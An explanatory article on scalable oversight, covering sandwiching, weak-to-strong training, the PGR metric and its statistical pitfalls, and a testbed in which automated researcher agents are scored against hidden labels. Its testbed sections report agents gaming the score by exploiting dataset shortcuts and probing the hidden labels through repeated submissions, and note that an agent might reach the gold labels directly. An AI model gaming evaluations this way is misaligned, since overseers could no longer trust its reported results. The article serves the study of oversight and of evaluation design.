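# Automated search for oversight methods scored against hidden correct answers

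## Weak-to-strong and sandwiching experiments, and why they hide the correct answers

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot reliably judge. Developers today steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's outputs and training reinforces the behaviour that earned high ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether the program follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, so their ratings would be a poor training signal.

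Researchers have proposed several remedies. In debate, a model argues both sides of a question before a human judge. In other schemes, a second model critiques the first model's work, or people break a large task into pieces small enough to check. It is hard to know whether these methods work on tasks that nobody can judge. Suppose a team uses one to train a model on such tasks, and the model's answers afterwards look excellent. The method may have succeeded, or it may have trained the model to write answers that only look excellent. To find out which, the team would have to judge the answers, and it needed the method because nobody could do that.

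Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) illustrates the difficulty with medical advice. Cotra observed that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies and could plausibly give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. By default it did not, because it continued a prompt much as a random internet user might. She asked how people who understand less medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell when they had it.

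Experimenters can get around this problem by choosing a task that the supervisor cannot judge but someone else can. They obtain the correct answers, withhold them from the supervisor, let the supervisor apply the method under test, and use the answers only to grade the result. Weak-to-strong and sandwiching experiments both follow this plan.

### Sandwiching

Cotra's own design places a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. The less capable group has to get the model to perform as well as it would under the more capable group's supervision. She gave three examples:

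- Software engineers fine-tune a model to write short functions, and then people who cannot code try to match that performance by some process of their own.
- Specialists in economics or physics fine-tune a model to answer long questions in their field, and people who know very little of the field try to match it.
- Speakers fluent in both English and French fine-tune a translation model, and people who know only one of the languages, perhaps with a dictionary for the other, try to match it.

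Cotra wanted tasks on which a model beats people, but she also wanted them to be "fuzzy", meaning that they have no sufficient training signal without human judgement. Go does not qualify, because the win or loss at the end of the game is a sufficient signal. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, probably makes moves that top players could not even recognise as good, but nobody needs to recognise them to train it.

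The experts' knowledge also has to be kept out of training. One commenter on the post worried that sandwiching would be too easy, because anyone who wants expert medical advice from GPT-3 can fine-tune it on a corpus of expert medical advice. That would improve the model but teach us nothing about oversight, since no such corpus will exist for work that exceeds every expert. Another commenter asked that experts and any data from them be entirely absent from training. Cotra agreed and said she should have stressed this condition more.

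In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic turned the untried proposal into a research procedure. They distinguish a model's capability from its alignment. A model is capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning on a moderate amount of good data, makes it perform well. It is misaligned on that task if it is capable in this sense but still performs badly when simply asked. The non-expert participants have the opposite problem, because they want the right result but lack the skill to produce or check it.

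The work then runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to align the model, revise their attempt, and stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts evaluate the result only after that, by comparing it with a model aligned under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers change the oversight method and start again. Bowman and colleagues want methods that eventually let people complete the inner loop correctly on the first attempt, without expert feedback, because people supervising a system more capable than any expert will have only the inner loop.

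Their own first experiment replaced the experts with questions whose correct answers were already known. The correct answers for a dataset are called *gold labels*, and the experimenter hides them from the supervisor and from any person or program searching for a better method. Using gold labels makes experiments much simpler, but it doesn't measure how well the model would have performed under the best expert supervision.

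A commenter on Cotra's post doubted that sandwiching could succeed. The commenter compared the non-experts to a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract but not the law, and the model to a lawyer who knows the law but not what she wants, and argued that people have faced this problem for centuries without finding a good solution. This may well be right, and it is a reason to expect low scores. It is a weaker objection to the experiment's design, because scoring against hidden answers would reveal the failure.

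### Weak-to-strong training

Sandwiching with people is slow, and each new method needs a fresh round of participants. In *Artificial Sandwiching*, Bowman (2022) considered replacing the non-expert human with a model. A commenter on the post accepted the idea, provided the small model still played the human's part, so that people could later use the resulting tools.

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, built a simpler setup, which they describe as resembling sandwiching. A small model, the *weak supervisor*, labels data, and a large model, the *strong student*, trains on those labels. The term *weak supervisor* also covers a non-expert person or a deliberately handicapped model. A small model cannot teach a large one a skill that the small model lacks. But a large model that can write complicated code has probably also learned, from pretraining on huge amounts of text, much of what it takes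 to judge whether code does what the user asked. Burns and colleagues hoped that flawed labels could elicit this knowledge by pointing the large model at the right task. The student might instead learn to reproduce the supervisor's labels, mistakes included.

Suppose the task is to judge which of two chat replies is better, and an experimenter has 5,000 pairs of replies with a gold label for each pair. She sets aside 1,000 pairs as a test set and splits the other 4,000 in half.

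1. **Train the weak supervisor.** She fine-tunes the small model on the first 2,000 pairs with their gold labels. On the test set it picks the better reply 66% of the time. She then has it judge the other 2,000 pairs, whose gold labels it never sees, and keeps its guesses as the weak labels.
2. **Train the strong student.** She fine-tunes the large model on those 2,000 pairs with the weak labels. It scores 71% on the test set.
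3. **Train the ceiling.** She takes a fresh copy of the large model and fine-tunes it on the same 2,000 pairs with gold labels. It scores 81%. This score is the *strong ceiling*, an estimate of what the large model can do at this task when the labels are right.

The student has closed 5 points of the 15-point gap between its weak supervisor and the ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of that gap it has closed, is about 0.33.

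One pair of replies from the second half shows where the 5 points could come from. A user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Reply A is long, well laid out and recommends hot water and bleach. Reply B recommends, in two lines, blotting the stain and using cold water with a mild wool detergent. The small model has learned that longer replies usually win, so it gives A a probability of 0.7, which becomes the label. A student that fits the labels closely will come to favour long replies too, while one that treats the 2,000 labels as a rough indication of the task and draws on what it has learned about wool will choose B, because bleach destroys wool. The test set contains similar pairs with gold labels, so a student's score on it shows which of these two behaviours the training produced.

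The weak supervisor first trains on gold labels, but for different pairs from the ones it later supervises. This training gives it whatever competence a model of its size can have, much as a human supervisor brings an education to the job. The gold labels for the questions it supervises stay hidden, as the table shows.

| Stage | Who uses gold labels | Who must not see them |
|---|---|---|
| Training the weak supervisor | The supervisor, for its own half of the data | The student |
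| Labelling the other half | Nobody | The supervisor, whose guesses become the weak labels |
| Training the student | Nobody | The student, and whoever designs or tunes the training method |
| Training the ceiling | A separate copy of the large model | The student |
| Grading on the test set | The experimenter's scoring program | The supervisor, the student and the method's designer, who gets back only a score |

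A method's designer can also change its score considerably by making a single decision with the correct answers in view. Burns and colleagues found that large students often improved early in training, then got worse as they began to fit the supervisor's errors. On their language tasks, stopping at the step with the best gold-label accuracy raised PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end, and by 10 over stopping according to the weak labels. They call this "cheating" and do not count it as a method, since a real supervisor would have no gold labels for deciding when to stop. Milder exposure to the answers is hard to avoid. The same team checked its results against the gold labels many times while developing its methods. To limit the effect, it kept its largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks out of development.

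### From answerable tasks to unanswerable ones

Both designs use tasks that people can answer to learn about tasks they can't, and Cotra gave an argument for why this might work. Suppose a set of techniques lets less capable people match more capable ones, in several domains and at several skill levels, and the experts' knowledge played no part in developing the techniques. Then there is no particular reason for the techniques to stop working when a model goes from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. The argument depends heavily on keeping expert knowledge out of the techniques, which is why experimenters take so much care to hide the answers. It also extends only to models slightly more capable than the best humans.

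Burns and colleagues name two ways their setup may be easier than the real problem. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, having trained on so much human text, so a student under human supervision could easily learn to imitate its supervisor's errors. Today's large models had no comparable practice at imitating small models, and in these experiments the larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than the smaller ones did. Second, pretraining text already contains human-level answers to many of the test questions, at least in some form. If models acquire superhuman knowledge, their training text may contain no such examples of it, and it may be harder to draw out. Both differences would make today's scores too optimistic, by an amount that nobody has measured.

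### Why a hidden-label score suits automated search

When a scoring program holds the gold labels, an AI agent can search for better methods in place of a person. Such an agent, called an *automated researcher*, proposes methods, runs the experiments and revises the methods in response to scores. Hidden-label experiments suit it because each result is a single number, so it can compare any two methods. Burns and colleagues list among the advantages of their setup that it needs no human participants and so gives fast feedback. Anyone can also run it with small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine agents to work on the problem at Anthropic. They chose a model pair (one supervisor and one student) small enough that each fine-tuning run took less than two hours.

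The score also does not depend on the agent's opinion or write-up of its own work, which matters more as agents write more persuasively. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that alignment research is full of fuzzy tasks, meaning tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Agents doing such work could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments without intending to deceive. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, call weak-to-strong training "outcome-gradable". They removed the labels from the agents' working environment, and the agents submitted predictions to a remote server that returned a PGR.

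Only a minority of alignment problems can be graded by outcome. Anthropic's announcement of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), says the team chose weak-to-strong training because it has one objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are much less neat. Outcome grading does extend somewhat beyond weak-to-strong training. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), using public benchmarks for the scores. Anthropic's larger hope is that agents will find weak-to-strong methods that work across domains, which developers could then use to train models to evaluate fuzzier research that has no answer key.

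That hope needs the methods to be general, and a high score on one dataset does not show that they are. Human researchers had already run into this problem. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues raised PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for their widest gap between supervisor and student by adding a training term that let the student keep its own confident predictions. On chess puzzles, they succeeded with a chain of intermediate models that each supervised the next, but this helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on judging chat replies. None of their methods worked consistently in every setting. An automated researcher can try far more variations than a human team, and it keeps whatever raises the score, including anything that works only because of some quirk in the data or the two models. Wen and colleagues report that their agents were particularly good at finding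 ways to exploit such quirks. It is therefore still an open question whether agents optimizing a hidden-label score find general ways for a weak supervisor to oversee a strong model, or methods that fit only the setting in which they searched.

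## Scoring an oversight method against hidden labels

Any flaw in the score that guides an automated researcher will end up in the methods it finds. Most weak-to-strong experiments use PGR, which Burns and colleagues defined as

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

All three terms are accuracies on the same test set. If the weak supervisor answers 65% of the test questions correctly, the strong student 69% and the strong ceiling 75%, the student has gained 4 points of a possible 10, so its PGR is 0.4. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

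For a single dataset and model pair, the weak and ceiling accuracies are constant, so PGR ranks methods in the same order as accuracy. Dividing by the gap matters only when comparing or combining results across datasets or model pairs, because a 4-point gain in accuracy may close nearly all of the gap in one case and very little of it in another.

### How precisely a test set measures PGR

A test set is only a sample of the possible questions, and a different sample would give slightly different accuracies. For a model that answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error (the typical size of this fluctuation) is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 questions, it is about 1.5 points for the supervisor and the student above, and 1.4 for the ceiling. PGR depends on differences of 4 and 10 points, so errors of this size affect it proportionally more than they affect accuracies of 65% or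 75%.

To a first approximation, small errors in the three accuracies change PGR by

[student error − (1 − PGR) × weak error − PGR × ceiling error] / (ceiling − weak)

Here the three errors have weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.4, and the divisor is 10 points. If the errors were independent, the standard error on PGR would be 0.18. In practice they are correlated, because all three models answer the same questions, so a test set with a few extra easy questions raises all three accuracies. If the correlation between any two models' right and wrong answers is 0.5, the standard error falls to about 0.13. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, so here it runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.65.

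A second method with a PGR of 0.5 would be ahead by ten questions in 1,000, which is well within the noise. The error shrinks with the square root of the test set's size, so narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take around 25,000 questions.

An experimenter can avoid this algebra by using the bootstrap. She draws 1,000 questions from the test set at random with replacement, recomputes all three accuracies and the PGR on that draw, repeats this a few thousand times, and reports the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. This accounts for the correlation as long as each draw uses the same questions for all three models.

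The bootstrap accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not in training. A number called the seed determines the random choices in a fine-tuning run, such as the order of the examples. A new seed gives a slightly different model, so the experimenter also has to retrain all three models with several seeds and measure how much the accuracies vary.

### When there is almost no gap to recover

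Suppose the weak supervisor scores 70.0%, the ceiling 70.1% and the student 71.5%. The student gains 1.5 points over the supervisor, and the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 0.1 points, so PGR is 15, or 1,500%. On 1,000 test questions, that gap is one question. With the same student answers, PGR would be undefined if the ceiling model had answered one question fewer correctly, and −1,500% if it had answered two fewer correctly.

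Published results contain scores like these. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for reward models, which predict the replies that raters prefer, trained on six preference datasets. In one set of runs, a small Qwen model supervised a larger one. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the weak supervisor scored 87.97% and the ceiling 88.05%. A student trained with the confidence term from Burns and colleagues scored 89.20%, which gives a PGR of 1537.5%. The test set has 1,222 items, so the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is one item. Across three seeds, the standard deviations of their accuracies were 0.48 and 0.42 points, about five times the gap. Random variation in which questions were sampled adds a further standard error of about 0.9 points to each accuracy.

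On the Anthropic Helpful dataset, the supervisor scored 71.05% and the ceiling was 71.31%, a gap of 0.26 points. The student used SEAM, a method in which the pretrained strong model writes rationales and the weak model picks the label. It scored 67.63%, which is 3.42 points below the supervisor, for a PGR of −1315.4%. On another dataset, HelpSteer3, a SEAM student with models from the Llama family lost 15.67 points, but the gap was 5.31 points and the PGR was −295.1%. The smaller loss has a PGR more than four times as negative because PGR divides by the gap.

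When the gap is negative, a worse student can get a higher PGR. Le and colleagues also tested their models on datasets other than the one they trained on. When Qwen models were trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, the supervisor scored 59.43% and the strong model trained on gold labels scored 58.40%. They report no PGR for such tests, but the formula would give 253% to a student that scored 56.82%, below both models, and −796% to one that scored 67.63%, above both.

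It is therefore worth testing whether the gap differs from zero before dividing by it. On 1,000 questions, with accuracies and correlations like those in the first example, a gap under about 3 points is hard to distinguish from zero. In the main experiments of Le and colleagues, four of the twelve gaps between supervisor and ceiling were under 1 point.

### Choosing the ceiling

A student can score above a PGR of 1, which Anthropic describes as the strong model's upper limit, because the ceiling in an experiment is only the accuracy of one model trained in one particular way. The students that Le and colleagues trained with their method ANCHOR, which penalises drift from the pretrained model's internal representations, scored 0.11 points above their ceilings on average.

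How the experimenter trains the ceiling therefore affects every score. In the first example, a student at 69% has a PGR of 0.4 under a ceiling of 75%. If better tuning of the learning rate or the number of passes through the data would have raised the ceiling to 80%, the PGR should have been 0.27. If a careless run had left the ceiling at 72%, the PGR would have been 0.57. A poorly tuned ceiling inflates every positive PGR, and this mistake is easy to make because researchers tend to spend weeks on their method and run the ceiling once with default settings. The experimenter may tune the ceiling, but not the student, on gold labels from a separate validation set, because the ceiling is not an oversight method.

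Some improvements help a model whether or not its labels are good. Burns and colleagues found one on the task of judging chat replies. Before training the student on weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of all the replies, ignoring which ones people preferred. This improved the student, but it also improved the ceiling, a strong model trained on gold labels, so they added the same step to the ceiling. PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. If they had kept the old ceiling, they would have credited weak supervision with a gain that came partly from extra pretraining. For example, suppose the weak supervisor scores 65%, and the extra step lifts the student from 69% to 71% and the ceiling from 75% to 77%. The correct PGR is 0.5, but the old ceiling would give 0.6.

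The ceiling's training data also matters. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained a student on easy questions with gold labels and hard questions labelled by weak models. The ceiling was the same kind of model trained on gold labels for the hard questions. On elementary mathematics questions from another benchmark, the student scored 76.19% and the ceiling 75.66%. The student's half-point lead may be noise or may come from its extra data. Training the ceiling on the easy questions too would help to distinguish these explanations.

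Their experiment also shows that "weak" can be ambiguous, since it can mean a single weak model or a group of them. In their method, several weak models train in turn, each concentrating on what the earlier ones got wrong, and then label the data together. On ARC, a set of school science questions, one weak model scored 54.02%, the group 57.04%, the student 58.70% and the ceiling 59.39%. The student's PGR is 0.87 measured from the single model and 0.71 measured from the group. The first figure is the right one for judging the whole method, because building a better supervisor is part of the method. With the second, any improvement to the supervisor also raises the score the student has to beat.

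Another choice is which models face unfamiliar data. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label corrupted ones to train a stronger model. Their ceiling model trained on gold labels for the corrupted images. On 11 of 19 kinds of corruption, the student did worse than its supervisor, so PGR was negative. Only the supervisor faced unfamiliar data in this setup, whereas in the tests of Le and colleagues, neither the supervisor nor the student had trained on the new dataset. Both groups call their tests out-of-distribution, but the tests measure different things. Readers can compare the results only if each group states what each model trained on.

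### Measures that do not divide by the gap

Plain accuracy is the better measure for deciding whether a trained model is good enough to use, or which supervisor to use. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on science questions under two supervisors, with a ceiling of 93.40% for both. With GPT-2 as supervisor, ordinary fine-tuning produced a student with 77.90% accuracy and a PGR of 0.46. With a more capable 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor, the student reached 88.10%, for a PGR of 0.45. The two PGRs are nearly identical, although the second student makes about half as many mistakes.

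The student's gain over the weak supervisor is the better measure when the gap is small or when there are too few gold labels to train a credible ceiling, because it doesn't divide by the gap and needs only two models. However, a gain of 3 points counts the same whether 3 or 30 points were available.

Le and colleagues add measures for tests on new data. The "source" is the dataset that the supervisor and student train on, and the "target" is a dataset that neither has trained on. The table shows these measures, calculated here from their accuracies for Llama models with HelpSteer3 as the source and Anthropic Helpful as the target. "Source ceiling" and "target ceiling" refer to the strong model trained on gold labels from the source and the target, respectively.

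| Measure (points) | Formula | Plain fine-tuning | SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over the weak supervisor | student − weak, on the source | 1.71 | −15.67 |
| Absolute out-of-distribution gain | student − weak, on the target | 1.46 | 9.95 |
| Net transfer score | out-of-distribution gain, minus any loss against the weak supervisor on the source | 1.46 | −5.72 |
| Transfer part of the shortfall | target ceiling − source ceiling, on the target | 11.66 | 11.66 |
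| Weak-supervision part of the shortfall | source ceiling − student, on the target | 6.56 | −1.93 |

The absolute out-of-distribution gain is the right measure of whether an improvement survives a change of data. SEAM looks excellent on this measure alone, partly because the supervisor scored only 52.96% on the target, barely better than guessing between two replies. The measure also leaves out performance on the source, where the SEAM student scored 58.36%, compared with its supervisor's 74.03%.

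The net transfer score subtracts the points lost on the source data from the points gained on the target data, so it suits a method that has to work on both. Weighting the two equally is a convention, and someone who will only use the model on new data has little reason to adopt it.

The last two rows split a student's shortfall on the target into two parts. The plain student scored 54.42% there, 18.22 points below a strong model trained on gold labels from the target itself. Of that gap, 11.66 points would remain even if the student had learned from perfect labels on the source, because the two datasets differ in their questions and in how raters judged the replies. The other 6.56 points come from the weak labels. Better supervision on the source can be expected to remove only the second part, so the split is useful for deciding what to fix. Over all the source and target pairs that Le and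 colleagues tested, the first part was much larger on average. The second part can be negative, as it is for SEAM, whose student beat the source ceiling on the target.

### Combining scores over several datasets

An agent climbing a score needs one number, and so does anyone who wants to say which of two methods is better overall. The rule for combining datasets can decide the answer. Suppose three methods have these PGRs on three datasets:

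| Method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | **0.65** | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.57 | **0.53** | 0.30 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | **0.45** |

Each rule picks a different winner. Comparing only A and C, the arithmetic mean favours A and the other two rules favour C.

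The arithmetic mean suits datasets that are a fair sample of the work ahead, where a success on one can make up for a failure on another. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so raising the PGR on a neglected dataset from 0.10 to 0.20 improves it as much as raising another from 0.45 to 0.90. This discourages an agent from specialising. The worst case is appropriate when a failure on any one dataset would rule the method out. Noise also pulls it down the most. If a method's true PGR is 0.5 on all three datasets and each measurement has a standard error of 0.13, the lowest of the three will average about 0.39, and adding datasets lowers it further.

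The same disagreement occurs in real results. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, Lang and colleagues report PGRs for ordinary fine-tuning of 46%, 4% and 21% on three question-answering datasets. Adding the confidence term gave 61%, −11% and 27%. The mean rises from 24% to 26%, while the worst case falls from 4% to −11%. The geometric mean doesn't work for the second method because the product of its scores is negative. A common fix is to raise any score below a small positive floor to that floor, but the result then depends on the floor. With three datasets and one score below the floor, lowering the floor from 0.01 to 0.001 cuts the combined score by more than half.

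None of these rules is reliable if one dataset has a tiny gap. For the six Qwen students that Le and colleagues trained with the confidence term, one per dataset, the arithmetic mean of the PGRs is about 345%. Yet their gains over the supervisor sum to −0.30 points, so on average the students did slightly worse than their supervisors. Dividing the sum of the gains by the sum of the gaps gives −4%, which describes the result much more fairly. This pooled PGR weights each dataset by the size of its gap. That is sensible when the gaps reflect how much there is to recover, but less so when one dataset happens to have a gap of 30 points and the others have 5.

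Burns and colleagues reported the median over their 22 language tasks. One extreme ratio can't distort the median, but a method could fail completely on ten of the 22 tasks without changing it. The median is therefore a reasonable summary for a reader who can also see the individual results, but a poor target for an agent, which could abandon nearly half the tasks without lowering its score. Anthropic identifies choosing metrics that agents can optimize without overfitting as the key bottleneck for this kind of research, and the rule for combining task results is part of that choice.

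### What to report

The three accuracies matter most, because anyone who has them can recompute the other scores or replace a combining rule they dislike. Le and colleagues published theirs, with standard deviations, which is how a reader can discover that 1537.5% rests on one test item. PGR should come with an interval over test questions, and the accuracies with their spread over seeds, since the two kinds of error have different causes. Three seeds give only a crude estimate of that spread, and the true value could easily be twice as large. For the first example, with invented figures for the spread, a full report would look like this:

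| Item | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 65.0% (standard deviation 0.5 over seeds) |
| Strong student | 69.0% (0.6) |
| Strong ceiling | 75.0% (0.4) |
| PGR | 0.40 (95% bootstrap interval 0.15 to 0.65) |
| Test set | 1,000 questions, the same for all three models |
| Seeds | 5, with all three models retrained each time |
| Ceiling training | Same questions and extra steps as the student, gold labels, settings tuned on separate validation data |

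An experimenter who reports results on several datasets should include one such table for each, alongside any combined score. She should also state how many methods she scored on the test set before choosing this one, because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high.

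## Building a weak-to-strong testbed for agents

Before agents search for oversight methods, an experimenter must build a testbed that the agents cannot change. It consists of the two models, the data, the rules for obtaining a score, and the existing methods that a new one has to beat. Wen and colleagues released their testbed with its code, datasets and baselines, so anyone can examine how each choice affects the scores.

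### The model pair

Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong student. Both are open-weight language models from Alibaba, with about half a billion and four billion parameters respectively. The supervisor was trained as a chat assistant. The student is a base model, trained only to continue text, so whatever it knows about judging an answer still has to be drawn out.

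The performance gap between the two models is large enough to keep the denominator of PGR well away from zero. The supervisor also does better than chance on all three tasks, so its labels carry information that a student can learn from. Finally, fine-tuning runs take under two hours, which lets each agent try many ideas. Nine agents shared about 800 hours of work in the main experiment, or 89 hours each, so an agent that trained one model at a time could fit in at least 44 runs, compared with three if each run took a day.

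A drawback of using small models is that the methods that work best on them may not work best on large ones. Wen and colleagues found that approaches based on reinforcement learning, or on putting worked examples in the prompt, mostly failed on their models, but they think these might work on more capable ones. Burns and colleagues found that their confidence term greatly improved their largest students but did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning on smaller ones, so an agent that searched only with small students could easily have discarded it.

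### The data

All three datasets consist of questions with two possible answers. In chat preference, the model decides which of two replies is better. In math and coding verification, it decides whether a proposed solution is correct. Each dataset has separate training data for the supervisor and the student. It also has two test sets, one from the same source as the training data (in-distribution) and one that differs from it (out-of-distribution).

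| Dataset | Training and in-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 | Source of the replies, and often what makes one better |
| Math verification | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 | Source of the problems |
| Coding verification | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO | Difficulty |

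The chat data changes the most. The HelpSteer datasets record people's judgements of model replies. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, mostly tests whether a model can tell a correct reply from a subtly wrong one. The paper observes that earlier benchmarks often took the better reply from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could score well by recognising the strong model's style. RM-Bench therefore uses GPT-4o to write most of both the good and bad replies.

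Liu and colleagues produced each reply in three styles: short, long, and long with Markdown formatting. In one of their examples, the correct reply explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and one reward model gave it 4.48. The same reply with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" got 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong reply got 4.66. When the wrong reply had the more attractive style, even state-of-the-art reward models scored 46.6%, which is worse than guessing. A student that had picked up a weak supervisor's preference for long replies would lose points on this test.

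For math, the new problems come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. It has two papers a year with 15 problems each, so the out-of-distribution split contains at most 60 distinct problems. Solutions to the same problem are likely to be similarly hard to judge, so a bootstrap on this split should resample whole problems. Resampling single solutions would make the confidence interval too narrow.

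In the coding data, the ceiling model may do as badly as the student on the harder problems. Burns and colleagues trained models on the correct moves for easy chess puzzles, and on the hardest puzzles the models did about as well as before training, or slightly worse. If a model trained on gold labels for easy programs also fails to improve on hard ones, there may be little gap to recover. Wen and colleagues report one chat PGR for in-distribution and out-of-distribution data combined, but separate figures would be more informative.

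An experimenter also has to look for *shortcuts*, patterns in a dataset that let a model predict the gold labels without the skill being measured. Suppose 80% of the solutions to easy coding problems are correct, but only 20% of those to hard problems are. A classifier that looked only at a problem's difficulty would score 80%. Wen and colleagues therefore balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every difficulty level. They also took the coding solutions from a variety of language models, to reduce the influence of any one model's style.

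Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues used a stricter control on their own math data in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They kept exactly one correct and one incorrect solution to each question, so the question alone could not predict the label.

Agents still found shortcuts in Wen and colleagues' math and coding data. The team therefore used only the chat data as its *search set*, the data whose scores guide the search, and kept math and coding for testing the resulting methods. But this meant the agents could specialise in chat without lowering their scores, so Wen and colleagues recommend that future searches use several domains together. Chen and colleagues later took a similar approach, having agents improve on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general capability.

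### Access to the answers

The agents work in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) that contain no gold labels, and they submit their predictions to a remote server for scoring. According to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization and PGR Metric*, an online summary of the project's code repository, new methods start from the weak supervisor's stored predictions, so the agents don't have to train it.

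This protection depends on how the experimenter runs the code. SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, another summary of the repository, warns that an agent run as an ordinary process on the experimenter's own machine may be able to reach the gold labels, which would invalidate its scores. The repository also lets experimenters run the agent in an isolated container or on rented cloud machines.

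Since the server receives only predictions, it cannot adjust the strong ceiling for the agent's method. Suppose an agent trains the student sixteen times and averages the predictions. Averaging would probably improve a model trained on gold labels too, but the server would still compare the averaged student with a ceiling from the original training procedure. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by adding their extra training step to the ceiling as well. Before reporting a PGR for an agent's best method, the experimenter should retrain the ceiling with every step that does not depend on the weak labels.

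Wen and colleagues let agents submit as often as they liked, and they acknowledge that this made cheating worse. They found that a limit suppressed the cheating only when it was extremely tight, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any limit loose enough to be practical, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and still cheated in the same ways.

Unlimited submissions are a problem because every score reveals something about the hidden labels. With 1,000 test questions and a 10-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, one more correct answer raises PGR by 0.01. An agent can change a single prediction, resubmit, and learn the correct answer from whether the score rises or falls, as some agents did. Rounding the returned score to the nearest 0.05 would slow this down, but it would also hide small real improvements.

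Wen and colleagues concede that these rules essentially make the test set a validation set, and they recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely held-out datasets. Not limiting submissions is reasonable as long as the experimenter has such a *final test*, meaning data that nobody has used to make any choices. Without one, the score at the end of the search shows only how well the agents did on data they had already used many times.

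### The baselines

Wen and colleagues compared the agents' scores with those of five existing methods, called baselines. They adapted four from earlier papers and tuned them by hand. The fifth involves no training.

| Baseline | How it works | What the weak supervisor contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak labels | Fine-tune the student on all of the supervisor's labels | Labels |
| Confident weak labels | Fine-tune the student only on examples where the supervisor is most confident | Labels, and the choice of examples |
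| Unsupervised elicitation | Have the strong model label the data itself, then fine-tune it on those labels | Nothing |
| Critic training | Use reinforcement learning to train the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor judge | The judgement that the critiques assist |
| Zero-shot prompting | Ask the strong model directly, with a carefully optimized prompt and no examples | Nothing |

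Most of the baselines have a PGR of around 0.2. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning the four trained methods on the chat data, and the best reached 0.23.

Zero-shot prompting and unsupervised elicitation are useful controls because they ignore the weak labels. If prompting alone gives a PGR of 0.2, a method that reaches 0.25 may gain very little from the weak supervisor's labels.

Unsupervised elicitation can be much more elaborate than a prompt. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, describe an algorithm that searches for a set of labels that fit together. It scores a set of labels by

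score = α × (sum of log probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

where α is a constant that sets the balance between the two parts. To calculate each probability, the algorithm shows the pretrained model all the other examples with their labels and measures how strongly it expects the label in question. A set scores well if the labels appear to follow a single idea, such as whether a solution is mathematically correct. Labelling every solution "true" would also be very predictable, so the algorithm subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same problem both true. It starts from a few random labels, adds or revises one label at a time and usually keeps the changes that raise the score. The model then trains on the final labels.

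With Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, this method matched training on gold labels on one math dataset and one dataset of common misconceptions, for a PGR of about 1. The testbed uses a simpler version with zero-shot prompts. According to SourcePulse, the repository also contains a version that puts examples in the prompt, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues left it out of their main experiments because Qwen3-4B-Base makes poor use of such examples. The baseline's score therefore depends heavily on which student model is used.

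How well the baselines work also depends on the weak supervisor's accuracy. Burns and colleagues trained students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class with the most confident weak labels. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

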